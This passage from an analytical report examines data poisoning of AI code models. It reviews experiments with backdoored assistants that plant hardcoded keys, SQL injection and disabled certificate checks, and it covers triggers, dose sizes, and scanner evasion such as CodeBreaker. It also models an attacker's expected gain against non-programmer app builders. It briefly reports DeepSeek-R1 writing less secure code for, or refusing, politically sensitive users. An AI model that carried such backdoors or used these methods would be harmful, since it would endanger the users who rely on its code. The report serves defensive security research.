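Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran the largest experiment with professionals, reported in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*. They divided 30 developers from three companies, who averaged ten years' programming experience, into three groups of ten. One group had a generation tool, which wrote code from a description in English. Another had a completion tool, which suggested the next bit of code as they typed. The third had no AI tool. All three groups could search the internet. The researchers had tampered with both AI tools, but did not tell the participants this or the main purpose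 of the study.

Each developer had to store social security numbers securely by encrypting them, fetch student records from a database, and look up the internet address of a website. The poisoned model had four flaws to offer:

- For encryption, it suggested a key written into the code, so anyone with the code could decrypt the data. It also suggested a weak encryption mode called ECB, which can reveal patterns in the data.
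- For the database, it pasted the user's text straight into the query, so an attacker could slip in a database command (SQL injection).
- For the address lookup, it added the option `shell=True`, which can let an attacker slip in commands for the server to run.

All of this code worked. The table gives the share of developers whose final code had each flaw and, in brackets, the share who got it by accepting the planted suggestion.

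| Flaw | No AI tool | Completion tool | Generation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key written into the code | 44% | 80% (40%) | 100% (90%) |
| Weak encryption mode | 11% | 30% (30%) | 80% (80%) |
| SQL injection | 90% | 80% (30%) | 90% (90%) |
| Command injection | 20% | 50% (30%) | 70% (70%) |

Developers with the generation tool accepted the planted code in 70% to 90% of cases. Most gave the tool a short description, skimmed the result and checked that it worked. Like non-programmers, they judged the program by what it did. Four of the ten weren't confident that they understood their own code.

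The completion tool did less damage, less because its users were vigilant than because they typically began by searching the internet. When they pasted in a complete piece of code, the tool had nothing to suggest. The developers without AI were also partly lucky. For the address lookup, eight of them used a standard function without considering the `shell` option, which is off by default. Several chose a secure encryption mode because the documentation recommended it. The database query had no safe default, and nine of ten wrote the flaw themselves.

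The 12 security specialists among the participants did no better overall than the others, although Oh and colleagues had expected them to. Years of programming experience made no statistically significant difference either. None of the eight specialists who had an AI tool used a secure encryption key. When the researchers asked afterward, most of the specialists already knew about the security issues. One explained that the rush to finish had left no time to make the code secure. Accepting faulty code therefore doesn't always mean that a person failed to recognize the fault. Some people may have known about it and not tried to fix it, which an employer could change.

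There were exceptions. One specialist using the generation tool rewrote the database query safely and filtered dangerous characters out of the address lookup. Another developer ignored the tool for the address lookup because they had noticed on an earlier task that seeing its answer first made it hard to think of alternatives. The percentages are rough because each group had ten people, but the difference between using the generation tool and using no tool is large for everything except the database query.

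A second study tested CodeBreaker, an attack that disguises its insecure code so that security scanners miss it. Ten programmers, six of them with security experience, used a poisoned model to build a web page that displays product categories from another service. The model offered two planted snippets. One displayed the data in a way that can let an attacker run scripts in a visitor's browser. The other turned off the check that confirms a server's identity, using `bool(0)` instead of the usual `False`.

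Nine of the ten participants accepted at least one of the planted pieces of code unchanged. The tenth modified the code slightly, out of general dissatisfaction with the quality of AI tools, but left the malicious part in. The participants also completed a different task with a clean model and accepted its code at a similar rate, which suggests that the poisoned code didn't make them suspicious. Disguising `False` as `bool(0)` would be unnecessary with non-programmers, who would understand neither.

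Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Aware but Unprepared*, studied somewhat less expert users. They gave 61 undergraduates in a security class a poisoned assistant and two tasks, encryption and running a system command, without mentioning security. The insecure code was submitted by 58 students in the first task and 60 in the second. The study had no comparison group using a clean model, so some students might have made the same mistakes anyway. The result is still striking because 51 of the students had already completed a security course.

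Distrust of AI-generated code did little to protect the students. Before the tasks, 31 of them had said they distrusted its security, and 28 of those 31 still submitted the insecure encryption code. The other three were the only students who avoided it. Only one of them had received the insecure suggestion and replaced it. The other two had asked for a secure encryption mode in their prompts, which a non-programmer usually wouldn't know to do, so the model never suggested the weak one.

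### How large the gap can be when users accept code

Given these results, non-programmers could not do much worse than the professionals or the students when they accept code. If professionals with a generation tool let through 70% to 90% of the planted flaws, non-programmers who let through all of them would be only 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the professionals, and at most five points worse than the students. Professionals are able to notice more flaws than non-programmers, but under these conditions most of the professionals didn't use that ability.

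The gap between professionals and non-programmers could be larger outside the laboratory. The professionals had limited time and no real users to protect, and Oh and colleagues paid them $12. The planted flaws were also somewhat specialized. More programmers might object to a database rule that lets anyone read all the data, as one of Bappy and colleagues' engineers objected to the profile feature. But the gap may have narrowed since these experiments. The poisoned assistants wrote pieces of code short enough to read in a minute, while a current agent can write an entire booking site at once. A professional who accepts that site after a glance has seen hardly more of its code than the physiotherapist has.

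If planted flaws reach users much more often in non-programmers' applications, the main reason is probably what happens after the code is accepted. A professional's code may still go through the other checks of a conventional release, most of which the physiotherapist's site never gets. Professionals may also return to the code months later to fix something else and notice the problem then. The three poisoning experiments ended when participants handed in their code, so they can't show how many of the accepted flaws a company would have caught before release. A professional who works alone and never rereads the code may be little better protected than a non-programmer.

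No published study appears to have tested non-programmers with a poisoned app builder. The closest is Park and colleagues' study of students, all of whom had at least two years of programming experience. Repeating that experiment with non-programmers would probably reveal little, because accepting code means something different for people who never look at it. Researchers would instead have to check whether users discover the flaw while trying out the application, understand a warning about it, or ask for help before they publish.

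## Experiments on poisoning code models

In the user studies with poisoned assistants, the researchers trained the models themselves. An outside attacker can't do that to a commercial model and has to hope that an AI company will collect the attacker's material for training. The danger depends on how much material an attack needs, whether its effect survives the rest of the training, and how reliably the model writes the intended flaw.

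### How crafted text plants a flaw

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. In the earlier example of the trigger "clinic", most booking sites in the training data would have secure database rules, but those that mention a clinic would have open rules. Training makes the model more likely to produce each pattern in its own context, without anyone giving it an instruction or altering the software that runs it.

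Companies usually train a model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large amount of text and code, much of it from the public web. In post-training, the company uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions. Attackers can try to add poisoned data to either phase, or they can poison a model of their own and publish it for others to use.

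The attacker wants the flaw to appear with the trigger and stay away without it. Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, write this goal as a sum of two probabilities, which the attacker tries to make as large as possible:

Pr(flaw | trigger) + Pr(no flaw | no trigger)

The first probability is the attack success rate. The second matters because a model that wrote insecure code for everyone would do badly in the company's own tests. Models also write many accidental flaws, so an attack success rate means little unless it is compared with how often the same flaw appears without the trigger.

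### Early attacks on autocomplete

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) showed in *You Autocomplete Me* that poisoning could work on tools that suggest code as a programmer types. In one attack, they tried to make the tool suggest ECB, a weak encryption mode that also appeared in the later user studies. They trained a tool based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on crafted files, and the chance that ECB was its top suggestion rose from 0% to 100%.

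The researchers also aimed the attack at a single software project, which they identified by text its files had in common. ECB became the top suggestion 73% of the time in that project and almost never in others. An attacker can therefore target specific victims, and people who test the tool on other code would probably not notice anything wrong.

A company could still scan its training data for insecure code and throw out the crafted files, so later attacks tried to evade these scans. In *TrojanPuzzle* (2023), Aghakhani, Manoel and colleagues left part of the insecure code out of the poisoned files, and the model filled the gap with a word from the user's own code. CodeBreaker, which Yan, Wang and colleagues introduced in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024), disguised the insecure code both in the training data and in the code the model wrote.

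Users of a code model won't type an attacker's secret phrase, so the trigger has to be something they would write anyway. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) point out in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* that the choice of trigger determines who the victims are. A company's license notice, for example, would target that company's programmers. A non-programmer supplies no such code, but the ordinary words in their description could serve as a trigger.

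### How many poisoned documents it takes

These early models were small. It was reasonable to think that a few crafted files would not affect a model trained on hundreds of billions of words. Researchers usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data, and if an attack needed a fixed percentage, larger models would be harder to attack because the attacker would have to place far more text.

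Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger.

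The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to how well the poisoning worked.

One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution. Another possible reason, which I think is more basic, is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them doesn't change what the model learns about it.

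But gibberish is about the simplest behavior an attacker could plant. Souly and colleagues also got models to switch from English to German and to comply with harmful requests, but they did not test flawed code. To write a flawed booking site, a model has to produce code that works, put the flaw in the right place and leave the rest of the code unaffected. The researchers also measured the gibberish in models that had not gone through post-training. In the language-switching experiment, the backdoor gradually weakened as they continued training on clean text.

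### Whether a backdoor survives later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned to make the models output one fixed command when a trigger appeared. They then gave each model three rounds of clean post-training, using examples of good answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and practice tasks with results a program could check.

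They compared two triggers. The everyday one was a folder name containing a particular company's name, which might well come up in that company's own work. The rare one was a string of unusual characters that hardly ever occurs in normal text. The table gives the share of prompts for which the finished model produced the command at least once in 32 tries.

| Model size (parameters) | Everyday trigger | Rare trigger |
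|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Clean post-training barely weakened the everyday backdoor in the largest model. Its success rate was 92.0% after the first round, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did as well as clean models on tests of general ability. The everyday trigger also worked with folder names that were not in the poisoned documents, so the models had learned a general pattern.

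Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries works favors the attacker. A backdoor that fired on only 8% of individual attempts could reach 93% on this measure. Hu and colleagues justify the measure by pointing out that an agent in use would encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. That reasoning holds for an attacker who doesn't care which victim is hit, but the measure doesn't show the risk to any one application.

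The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were worded. Some imitated conversations with an assistant, while others stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose. For the largest model and the everyday trigger, the success rate was 3.2% with conversations and 92.7% with prose. The researchers suspect that post-training easily overwrites a learned way of responding but not a false claim the model has learned. Ordinary prose is also harder for companies to filter out of their data than fake conversations.

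The strong results also required a lot of poisoned data. At 0.1% of the training data, the attacker supplied 100 million tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts, but only once each, with the rare trigger and the largest model. In the run they used for comparison, the full amount made the command appear at least once in 32 tries on 20.0% of about 1,000 test prompts. A tenth of that amount gave a rate of 0.8%, and 0.0005% of the training data, about 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, gave 1.4%, or around 14 prompts. The smallest amount had a higher rate than one 20 times as large, which the researchers attributed to noise.

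Souly and colleagues used slightly fewer tokens than that smallest dose and reliably got their models to produce gibberish. The near-constant number of documents they found therefore seems to depend heavily on the behavior, and 250 is not the number needed for every backdoor. Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so their experiment doesn't show whether the number stays constant for harder behaviors. It also doesn't test an everyday trigger with a small dose, the combination that would worry an app builder most.

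We also can't learn much about flawed code from a fixed command. The model only had to reproduce a memorized string, whereas a rule that leaves a database open has to fit the application's tables. Hu and colleagues consider subtle flaws in generated code particularly concerning, but leave open whether pretraining can plant them as durably as a fixed command.

### Getting the documents into the training data

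A published document may not end up in a company's training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely text is to get there through comments on other people's websites. The researchers simulated the comments by replacing real ones with their own text in saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then ran the pages through an open pipeline for preparing training data.

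About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The text survived extraction from the page in 71.9% of those cases, and 5.5% of what remained passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get 250 documents into the data at that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider this feasible with automated tools. Most of those pages would have nowhere to comment, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments.

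This probably makes the attack look easier than it is. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain only a small fraction of the text in 250 of those documents. Real websites also have spam filters, which the simulation left out. And at a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to get in the roughly 500,000 documents behind the 92.7% result. So far, the attack that planted a precise behavior has needed far more documents than the ones that planted crude behaviors.

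Publishing a code repository may be a better way to poison a code model than posting comments. Schuster and colleagues noted that anyone can publish a repository and that its owner can inflate the popularity ratings companies use to select training data. A repository also holds far more text than a comment. Graf and colleagues' percentages don't apply to poisoning through repositories.

Their training experiments also complicate the claim that larger models are easier to poison. They planted a preference for one company over its competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. At the highest dose, pretraining shifted the preferences of the smallest and largest models by about 19 percentage points each. After post-training, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of the shift and the largest kept 2.6. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend.

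One experiment planted a preference between aircraft makers, which has no trigger and affects ordinary questions like those common in post-training. The other planted a command tied to an unusual context, which may never come up in post-training, in which case nothing would correct it. If that is the explanation, a flaw that appears only on clinics' booking sites would probably last longer than one that appears on every site. But the models also differed in size and training, and nobody has tested this directly.

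### Code formatting as a trigger

Tran and colleagues did test flawed code, but with a different kind of attacker, one who trains an open model further on poisoned examples and publishes the result as a helpful coding model. The trigger is a formatting style, the spacing and line breaks that an automatic formatter applies to a programmer's code. The programmer never types anything unusual, and the formatting doesn't affect what the code does.

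For each of five flaws, the researchers poisoned a 32-billion-parameter model and had it complete Python programs. Each cell in the table gives the share of completions with the flaw when the trigger was present, followed by the share when it was absent.

| Planted flaw | Test programs written by AI | Real programs doing related tasks | Random real programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input accepted without checks | 94.9% / 3.2% | 90.9% / 5.8% | 46.8% / 1.4% |
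| Scripts run in a visitor's browser | 94.1% / 17.7% | 95.2% / 9.5% | 83.2% / 0.6% |
| Outsiders' commands run on the server | 93.0% / 24.4% | 80.9% / 3.6% | 30.8% / 0.4% |
| Access to files outside the intended folder | 87.6% / 12.8% | 64.8% / 5.4% | 29.8% / 0.0% |
| SQL injection | 67.2% / 25.3% | 35.3% / 1.1% | 1.0% / 0.0% |

The paper's headline figure of 95% is close to the best case. The attack worked less often on random programs, partly because a program that never queries a database has no place for a SQL injection. But even on real programs that did query one, it worked only about a third of the time. The researchers think the original model's careful training made SQL injection harder to plant.

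The study used CodeQL both to select the flawed training examples and to evaluate the results. The percentages therefore show how often the model wrote code that CodeQL flags, which isn't quite the same as code an attacker could exploit. Poisoning also lowered the models' scores on two standard coding tests. The paper's abstract puts the loss at under 5% for the model in the first row, but the results show drops of 5.4 and 6.9 percentage points. The SQL injection model lost 11.6 points on one of the tests, which a buyer might notice when comparing it with the original.

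When the researchers added instructions that the code must be free of the flaw in question, the rates of flawed code with the trigger hardly changed, and for unchecked input the rate stayed at 94.9%. The poisoned training had tied the insecure code to the formatting, which the added instructions did not change. The reminders that reduced accidental flaws in Deng and colleagues' replays may therefore do little against planted ones.

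Tran and colleagues were thinking of experienced developers, who write some code themselves and let the model finish it. When a physiotherapist uses an app builder, the code's formatting comes from the builder's templates and the model's own earlier output, so a formatting trigger would target everyone who uses that builder. The attack would also require the company behind the builder to adopt a model from a source it had no good reason to trust.

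### Poisoning through votes

Some companies also train their models on users' feedback, such as thumbs up or down on an answer. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied how an attacker with an ordinary account could exploit this. The attacker could write prompts and vote on the model's answers, but could not write the answers. The attacker used prompts that led the model to give a bad answer some of the time, and upvoted that answer whenever it appeared.

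In the coding experiment, the bad answer switched off the check that confirms a server's identity when a program requests data from a financial service. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 of them poisoned. Afterward, 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended coding tasks contained the flaw. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

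Code was easier to poison than facts. The researchers also used similar amounts of feedback to try to teach the model about an invented animal and false financial news. The model often picked the false claims in multiple-choice questions, but in open-ended answers it reverted to what it had learned before. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than introducing something new. Models already leave database tables open by accident, so an attacker who wanted more open tables would be strengthening an existing behavior.

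The number of poisoned votes again mattered more than their share. In the financial news experiment, 100 poisoned items among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate of false multiple-choice answers from 34% to 73%.

However, the attack's success depends on how the company uses the votes. When the researchers repeated the invented-animal experiment with another common training method, the false claim turned up in only about 11% of multiple-choice answers, compared with 51% to 65% in the main experiment. That effect is clearly much weaker, though the researchers call the two comparable. They did not repeat the coding experiment with this method. The 7-billion-parameter models are also far behind current ones, and a real company may discard suspicious votes before training. Because the attack had no hidden trigger, a company that tested ordinary requests of the same kind would have a good chance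 of seeing the flaw.

### What has turned up in released models

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew what they had planted. Outsiders examining a released model see only its output and have to work backward to the cause.

The best-known finding of this kind concerns DeepSeek-R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The security company CrowdStrike gave it 50 coding tasks and varied the description of who the code was for. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), 19% of the responses had vulnerabilities when the prompt contained no such description. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

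CrowdStrike sent each version of the prompt to the model 250 times, so the Tibet figure represents 68 vulnerable responses, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. A gap of that size would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and CrowdStrike tested 121 versions, so a few such gaps would be likely even if the descriptions made no difference. The Tibet figure is therefore weak evidence by itself, but the effect appeared for several topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive, which is more convincing. Another AI model judged which responses were vulnerable. It matched a human's judgment in 91% of 85 checked cases, which is decent, though the political words could have affected its results too.

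In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to build a complete web application, using a prompt that combined several of the sensitive topics. The application had a sign-up form and an admin panel but didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and see users' data. By comparison, a website for a football fan club had milder faults. The missing login check resembles the faults in vibe-coded sites, but CrowdStrike's comparison was informal, and the audits found the same kind of fault in applications with no political content.

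None of this shows that anyone planted the flaws. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to follow the government's political line led it to associate certain groups with negative things, which affected its code as a side effect. The model's refusals fit this explanation. The model declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after working out a detailed plan for the task.

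The small size of the effect also suggests that it wasn't sabotage. In Tran and colleagues' experiment, the trigger raised the rate of unchecked input in real programs from 5.8% to 90.9%. Mentioning Tibet raised DeepSeek-R1's rate of severe vulnerabilities by about eight percentage points, and nearly three quarters of the responses still had none. A saboteur would presumably want a larger effect. But a clumsy or diluted attack is still possible, since the low-dose backdoors in Hu and colleagues' experiment were also weak. Someone building a website for a Tibetan charity faces the same extra risk whatever the cause.

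There is better evidence that material made by criminals has reached released models. In November 2024, a user asked ChatGPT for a program to buy a cryptocurrency on a particular trading platform. The program sent the private key for the user's wallet to a scammer's web address. Within 30 minutes the wallet was empty and the user had lost about $2,500. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) describes how the scammers had spread documentation for their fake service across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers use. The real platform offered no official way for programs to trade on it, so there was probably little genuine documentation to offset the fake documentation.

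Chen and colleagues then tested whether this was an isolated case. They started from known scam websites, had AI models write ordinary programming requests related to each site's content, and gave the requests to four models released by OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. On average, 4.24% of the resulting programs contained a web address that at least one security service listed as malicious. The models could not search the web, so they must have learned the addresses in training, copied them from the request, or made up plausible addresses that scammers happened to own.

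The rate for ordinary requests is surely much lower than 4.24%, because every request in the audit came from a scam site. The researchers also collected 1,377 requests that all four models had failed and tried them on seven models released in 2025. Between 12.9% and 47.3% of the requests produced a malicious address. These were the hardest cases they had, and about a quarter of the requests already mentioned a scam address or domain. Chen and colleagues say the figures are not estimates for normal use. The figures do show that the problem continued into a second generation of models.

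Whether this counts as data poisoning depends on whether the scammers were targeting the models as well as human programmers. They may have written the documentation only for the programmers, and the models picked it up too. The result for the user was the same either way, and the scammers didn't need access to an AI company, a secret phrase or any knowledge of how the model was trained.

Neither the DeepSeek results nor the scam addresses confirm that someone deliberately poisoned a commercial code model. To confirm that, investigators would need to find the crafted documents in the training data and show that a model trained without them doesn't write the flaw. Outsiders can't do this for a model whose training data is secret. An ordinary flaw, such as an open database table, would give them even less evidence because, unlike a scammer's web address, it doesn't point to anyone.

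## How the absence of review changes an attacker's gain from poisoning

Poisoning a code model takes work, and an attacker who wants money gains nothing from a planted flaw until someone deploys it in an application with something worth stealing. The attacker will therefore care about who uses the model as well as how well the poisoning works, because the users and the checks on their code determine how many flaws reach deployed applications.

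Florêncio and Herley (2013), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, used this kind of accounting to explain why, by the estimates they cite, fewer than 5% of internet users have an account hijacked in a given year, even though most users ignore most security advice. They argue that an attacker who targets everyone at once earns the average return across all targets, including those on whom the attack fails.

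They give the example of people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose that 1% of users do this, and that software can discover the dog's name for 1% of users and the bank username for 1%. An attack on a million users then opens one account, and if a hundred criminals have the same idea, they have to share it. The attack is therefore unprofitable even though the password is weak.

### A model of the gain

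Florêncio and Herley calculate an attacker's expected profit. For each user attacked, they multiply the chance that the user falls for the attack by what the attacker would gain. They add up the results, multiply the total by the chance that a bank or other service provider fails to stop the fraud, and subtract the attacker's costs. The model below is this report's own adaptation of theirs to poisoning, and nobody has tested it against data.

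Expected gain = N × f × s × x × v − C

- **N** is the number of applications people build with the poisoned model.
- **f** is the share of those applications in which the model writes the planted flaw. It depends on how often the trigger comes up and on the attack success rate.
- **s** is survival, the chance that the flaw gets past every check before the application goes live.
- **x** is the chance that the attacker exploits the flaw before someone repairs it.
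- **v** is what the attacker earns from one exploited application.
- **C** is the cost of the whole operation, from writing the poisoned documents to turning stolen data into money.

Review mainly affects s, which is the builder's acceptance rate times the chance that each later check misses the flaw. The formula may overstate the gain because it multiplies averages as if the terms were unrelated. They are probably related, since a company with valuable data is likely to check its code more carefully.

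### What each missing check contributes

Suppose a professional accepts planted code 80% of the time, the middle of the range that Oh and colleagues measured with their generation tool. A colleague who reviews the change then misses half of the accepted flaws, and an automated scanner misses 70% of those the colleague missed. These last two rates are unmeasured assumptions. The non-programmer accepts everything, has no colleague to review it, and uses an equally good scanner.

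| | Professional team | Non-programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Builder accepts the flaw | 0.8 | 1 |
| Colleague misses it | 0.5 | No colleague |
| Scanner misses it | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Survival (s) | 0.28 | 0.7 |

A planted flaw is 2.5 times as likely to go live in the non-programmer's application as in the team's. The non-programmer's higher acceptance rate accounts for only a factor of 1.25, and the lack of a colleague's review accounts for the other factor of 2. When a professional works alone, the flaw's survival rate is 0.56, which is closer to the non-programmer's rate than to the team's.

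The ratio depends on what the team does. If the colleague approves whatever the author accepted, perhaps because an agent wrote more code than anyone can read, the ratio falls to 1.25. If the colleague does review the code and the company also pays for a security test that misses half of the remaining flaws, it rises to 5. The scanner's miss rate doesn't affect the ratio as long as it is the same for both groups. But someone who can't judge a scanner's findings may dismiss a correct one. If non-programmers ignored half of the correct alarms, their miss rate would rise from 0.7 to 0.85, and the ratio without the security test would be about 3. All these figures assume that the checks fail independently. A colleague and a scanner that overlook the same kinds of flaw give less protection than the multiplication suggests.

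The attacker usually can't poison a model for only one group. If half of a model's applications come from teams and half from non-programmers, average survival is 0.49, or 1.75 times the figure for teams alone. Florêncio and Herley describe a free-rider effect in which careless users escape harm because enough careful ones make an attack unprofitable. The reverse could also happen if a large number of new builders who check nothing make an attack profitable. Teams using the same model would then face an attack that nobody would have launched against them alone.

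### Applications that are already open

So far the model has left out cases where a planted flaw gives the attacker nothing new. If the physiotherapist's `bookings` table is already open by accident, for example, a stranger can copy the injury notes without anyone having poisoned anything.

Florêncio and Herley point out that an attack can work and still go unused because another one pays better. Researchers found a way to make payment terminals accept a European chip card without the correct PIN. Criminals had little reason to use it, because terminals in Europe also accepted American cards, which lacked that protection. An attacker who can find open databases with a script has a similar reason not to spend months poisoning a model.

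To account for this objection, we multiply the gain by (1 − b), where b is the share of applications already open to an equally easy attack. For non-programmers, we use b = 0.64, the share of audited applications with broken access control. For professional teams, we assume b = 0.1.

- Non-programmer: 0.7 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.252
- Professional team: 0.28 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.252

The attacker's advantage from targeting non-programmers disappears. The exact tie is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, but the two effects offset each other for a reason. Without review, accidental flaws get through along with the planted one, and they reduce the attacker's gain from planting it.

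The two groups are equal when the non-programmers' b is 0.6 plus 0.4 times the professionals' b. If no professional applications were open, the advantage would disappear once 60% of the non-programmers' applications were open. If some professional applications were open, that threshold would be higher.

The true figure is probably lower. The 64% counts every application with an access control flaw of any severity. Deng and colleagues rated only 71 of the 339 such flaws critical, so at most 71 of the 200 applications, or 35.5%, had a critical one. Their published totals also don't separate flaws that anyone can exploit from those that require an account. On the other hand, the 64% leaves out applications whose only serious fault was of another kind, such as injection. Still, 0.64 is generous to this objection. With b = 0.355, the non-programmer's figure is 0.45, about 1.8 times the professional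 team's.

The share of open applications can also fall. In Deng and colleagues' replays, adding security instructions to the harness made known flaws reappear less than half as often. If b fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 0.64 to about 0.3. Suppose app builders do a little better and lower b to 0.2, while planted flaws still get through as often as before.

| Assumption about open applications | Non-programmer | Professional team | Ratio |
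|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.70 | 0.28 | 2.5 |
| b = 0.64 and 0.1 | 0.252 | 0.252 | 1.0 |
| b = 0.355 and 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.252 | 1.8 |
| b = 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.252 | 2.2 |

Lowering b from 0.64 to 0.2 more than doubles what the attacker gains from non-programmers, even though the poisoning works no better. Fixing accidental flaws can therefore make planted ones relatively more valuable to an attacker.

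The fixes are still worth making. If the model wrote the planted flaw in 1% of applications, then in every 100 applications the fixes would close 44 that had been open to attack and give the attacker about 0.3 new ones.

The result also depends on planted flaws still getting through. A scanner that catches accidentally open tables will catch deliberately opened ones too. If the improvement that brought b down to 0.2 also halved the scanner's miss rate, the non-programmer's figure would be 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28, about where it started. A sensible attacker would therefore plant a flaw that new checks for common accidents could miss, such as a database rule that looks reasonable but has the wrong condition. Attackers can also disguise flaws to evade scanners, as CodeBreaker did, and the security reminders in Tran and colleagues' experiment hardly affected the planted flaws.

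### Many applications with the same weakness

Florêncio and Herley argue that diversity protects a population more than strength does. If one person uses a dog's name as a password and another uses a football team's, both passwords are weak, but an attack on either habit reaches few people. Users of an app builder don't have this protection, because the same model writes everyone's database rules. React, Vite, Tailwind CSS and shadcn-ui dominated the frontends in Deng and colleagues' collection, and applications built by the same agent looked highly similar.

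*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that Microsoft Windows had become a monoculture, like a region whose farmers all plant one crop. Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because the next computer was likely to be similar to the last. Spare computers help when one breaks down at random, but not when they all have the same flaw and an attack can reach them all. The report also argued that the risk was growing mainly among ordinary users, whose machines were becoming more powerful while their average skill fell. People who can now publish a database but can't read its rules fit that description.

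The comparison is limited because a worm uses each computer it infects to attack others, whereas an open table on one booking site doesn't give access to the next. The attacker still has to reach each site, although a script can do that. The computer industry association that published the report was also not neutral. It had warned about software monopolies during the antitrust case against Microsoft, but the argument about shared flaws doesn't depend on its motives.

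More recent work measures how repetitive AI-written applications are. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) used six models, including Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2, to generate 1,050 programs. They scanned some of these for flaws and noted which visible feature each flaw belonged to, such as a login, a file upload or a checkout. For each model, they built a table of the flaws that tended to come with each feature. They then tested whether the tables could predict flaws in other programs from their visible features alone.

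For kinds of application left out of the table, such as online shops, at least one predicted flaw was present in up to 85.67% of programs. The predictions covered up to 84.97% of the flaws the scanners found. The list of predictions for each program was fairly short, averaging about five flaw types for one scanner and eight for the other. Flaws carried over between kinds of application even more consistently than they recurred within one kind, which suggests that they come from how the model generally writes code.

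These figures measure agreement with scanners and don't count successful break-ins. Getting one prediction right is also easy if a model makes a particular mistake almost everywhere, such as failing to limit repeated requests. But the study shows that an outsider who knows which model built an application can make useful guesses about code they have never seen. Kahn and Hastings found similar repetition across different companies' products in their nine office scripts. All the email scripts shared one fault, all the file-sorting scripts shared another, and only three of the vulnerabilities were unique to one product.

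This repetition has two opposite effects for a poisoner. A planted flaw could appear in much the same form in thousands of applications, so one exploit might work on all of them. But repetition also makes accidental flaws easier to exploit in bulk, which raises b in the gain model. Anyone can pay for access to a model, generate some applications and build a table like Kordonsky and colleagues', without poisoning anything. A planted flaw that appears only with the trigger does have one advantage, because someone who profiles the model with ordinary requests won't see it.

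An attacker could also use one trigger for a whole platform. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the more effective trigger was text that the victim's own computer would supply. An app-building platform sends its model standing instructions with every customer's request, so the platform's name or a stock phrase in those instructions could be the trigger for all its customers. The share f would then be close to the attack success rate. However, the platform would set off the same trigger whenever it tested the model with its usual instructions. A narrower trigger, such as "clinic", is less likely to come up in tests but reaches far fewer applications.

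Uniformity also helps defenders once someone notices the flaw, because the builder can search all its projects for the same code. But replacing the poisoned model would protect only new applications, because those already online would keep the code it wrote.

### What one application is worth

A booking site with 40 clients is not an obvious target. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, explains why most people never face an attacker who studies them individually. An attacker who spends time on each victim reaches far fewer people than one who automates the attack. To make up for this, the attacker needs victims who are worth more than average and whose value is visible in advance, and the physiotherapist's site meets neither condition.

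Poisoning doesn't require the attacker to attend to each victim individually, at least until it's time to use the flaws. It is what Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls a scalable attack, one in which doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost. Writing the poisoned documents takes the same work whether the model later builds a thousand applications or a million.

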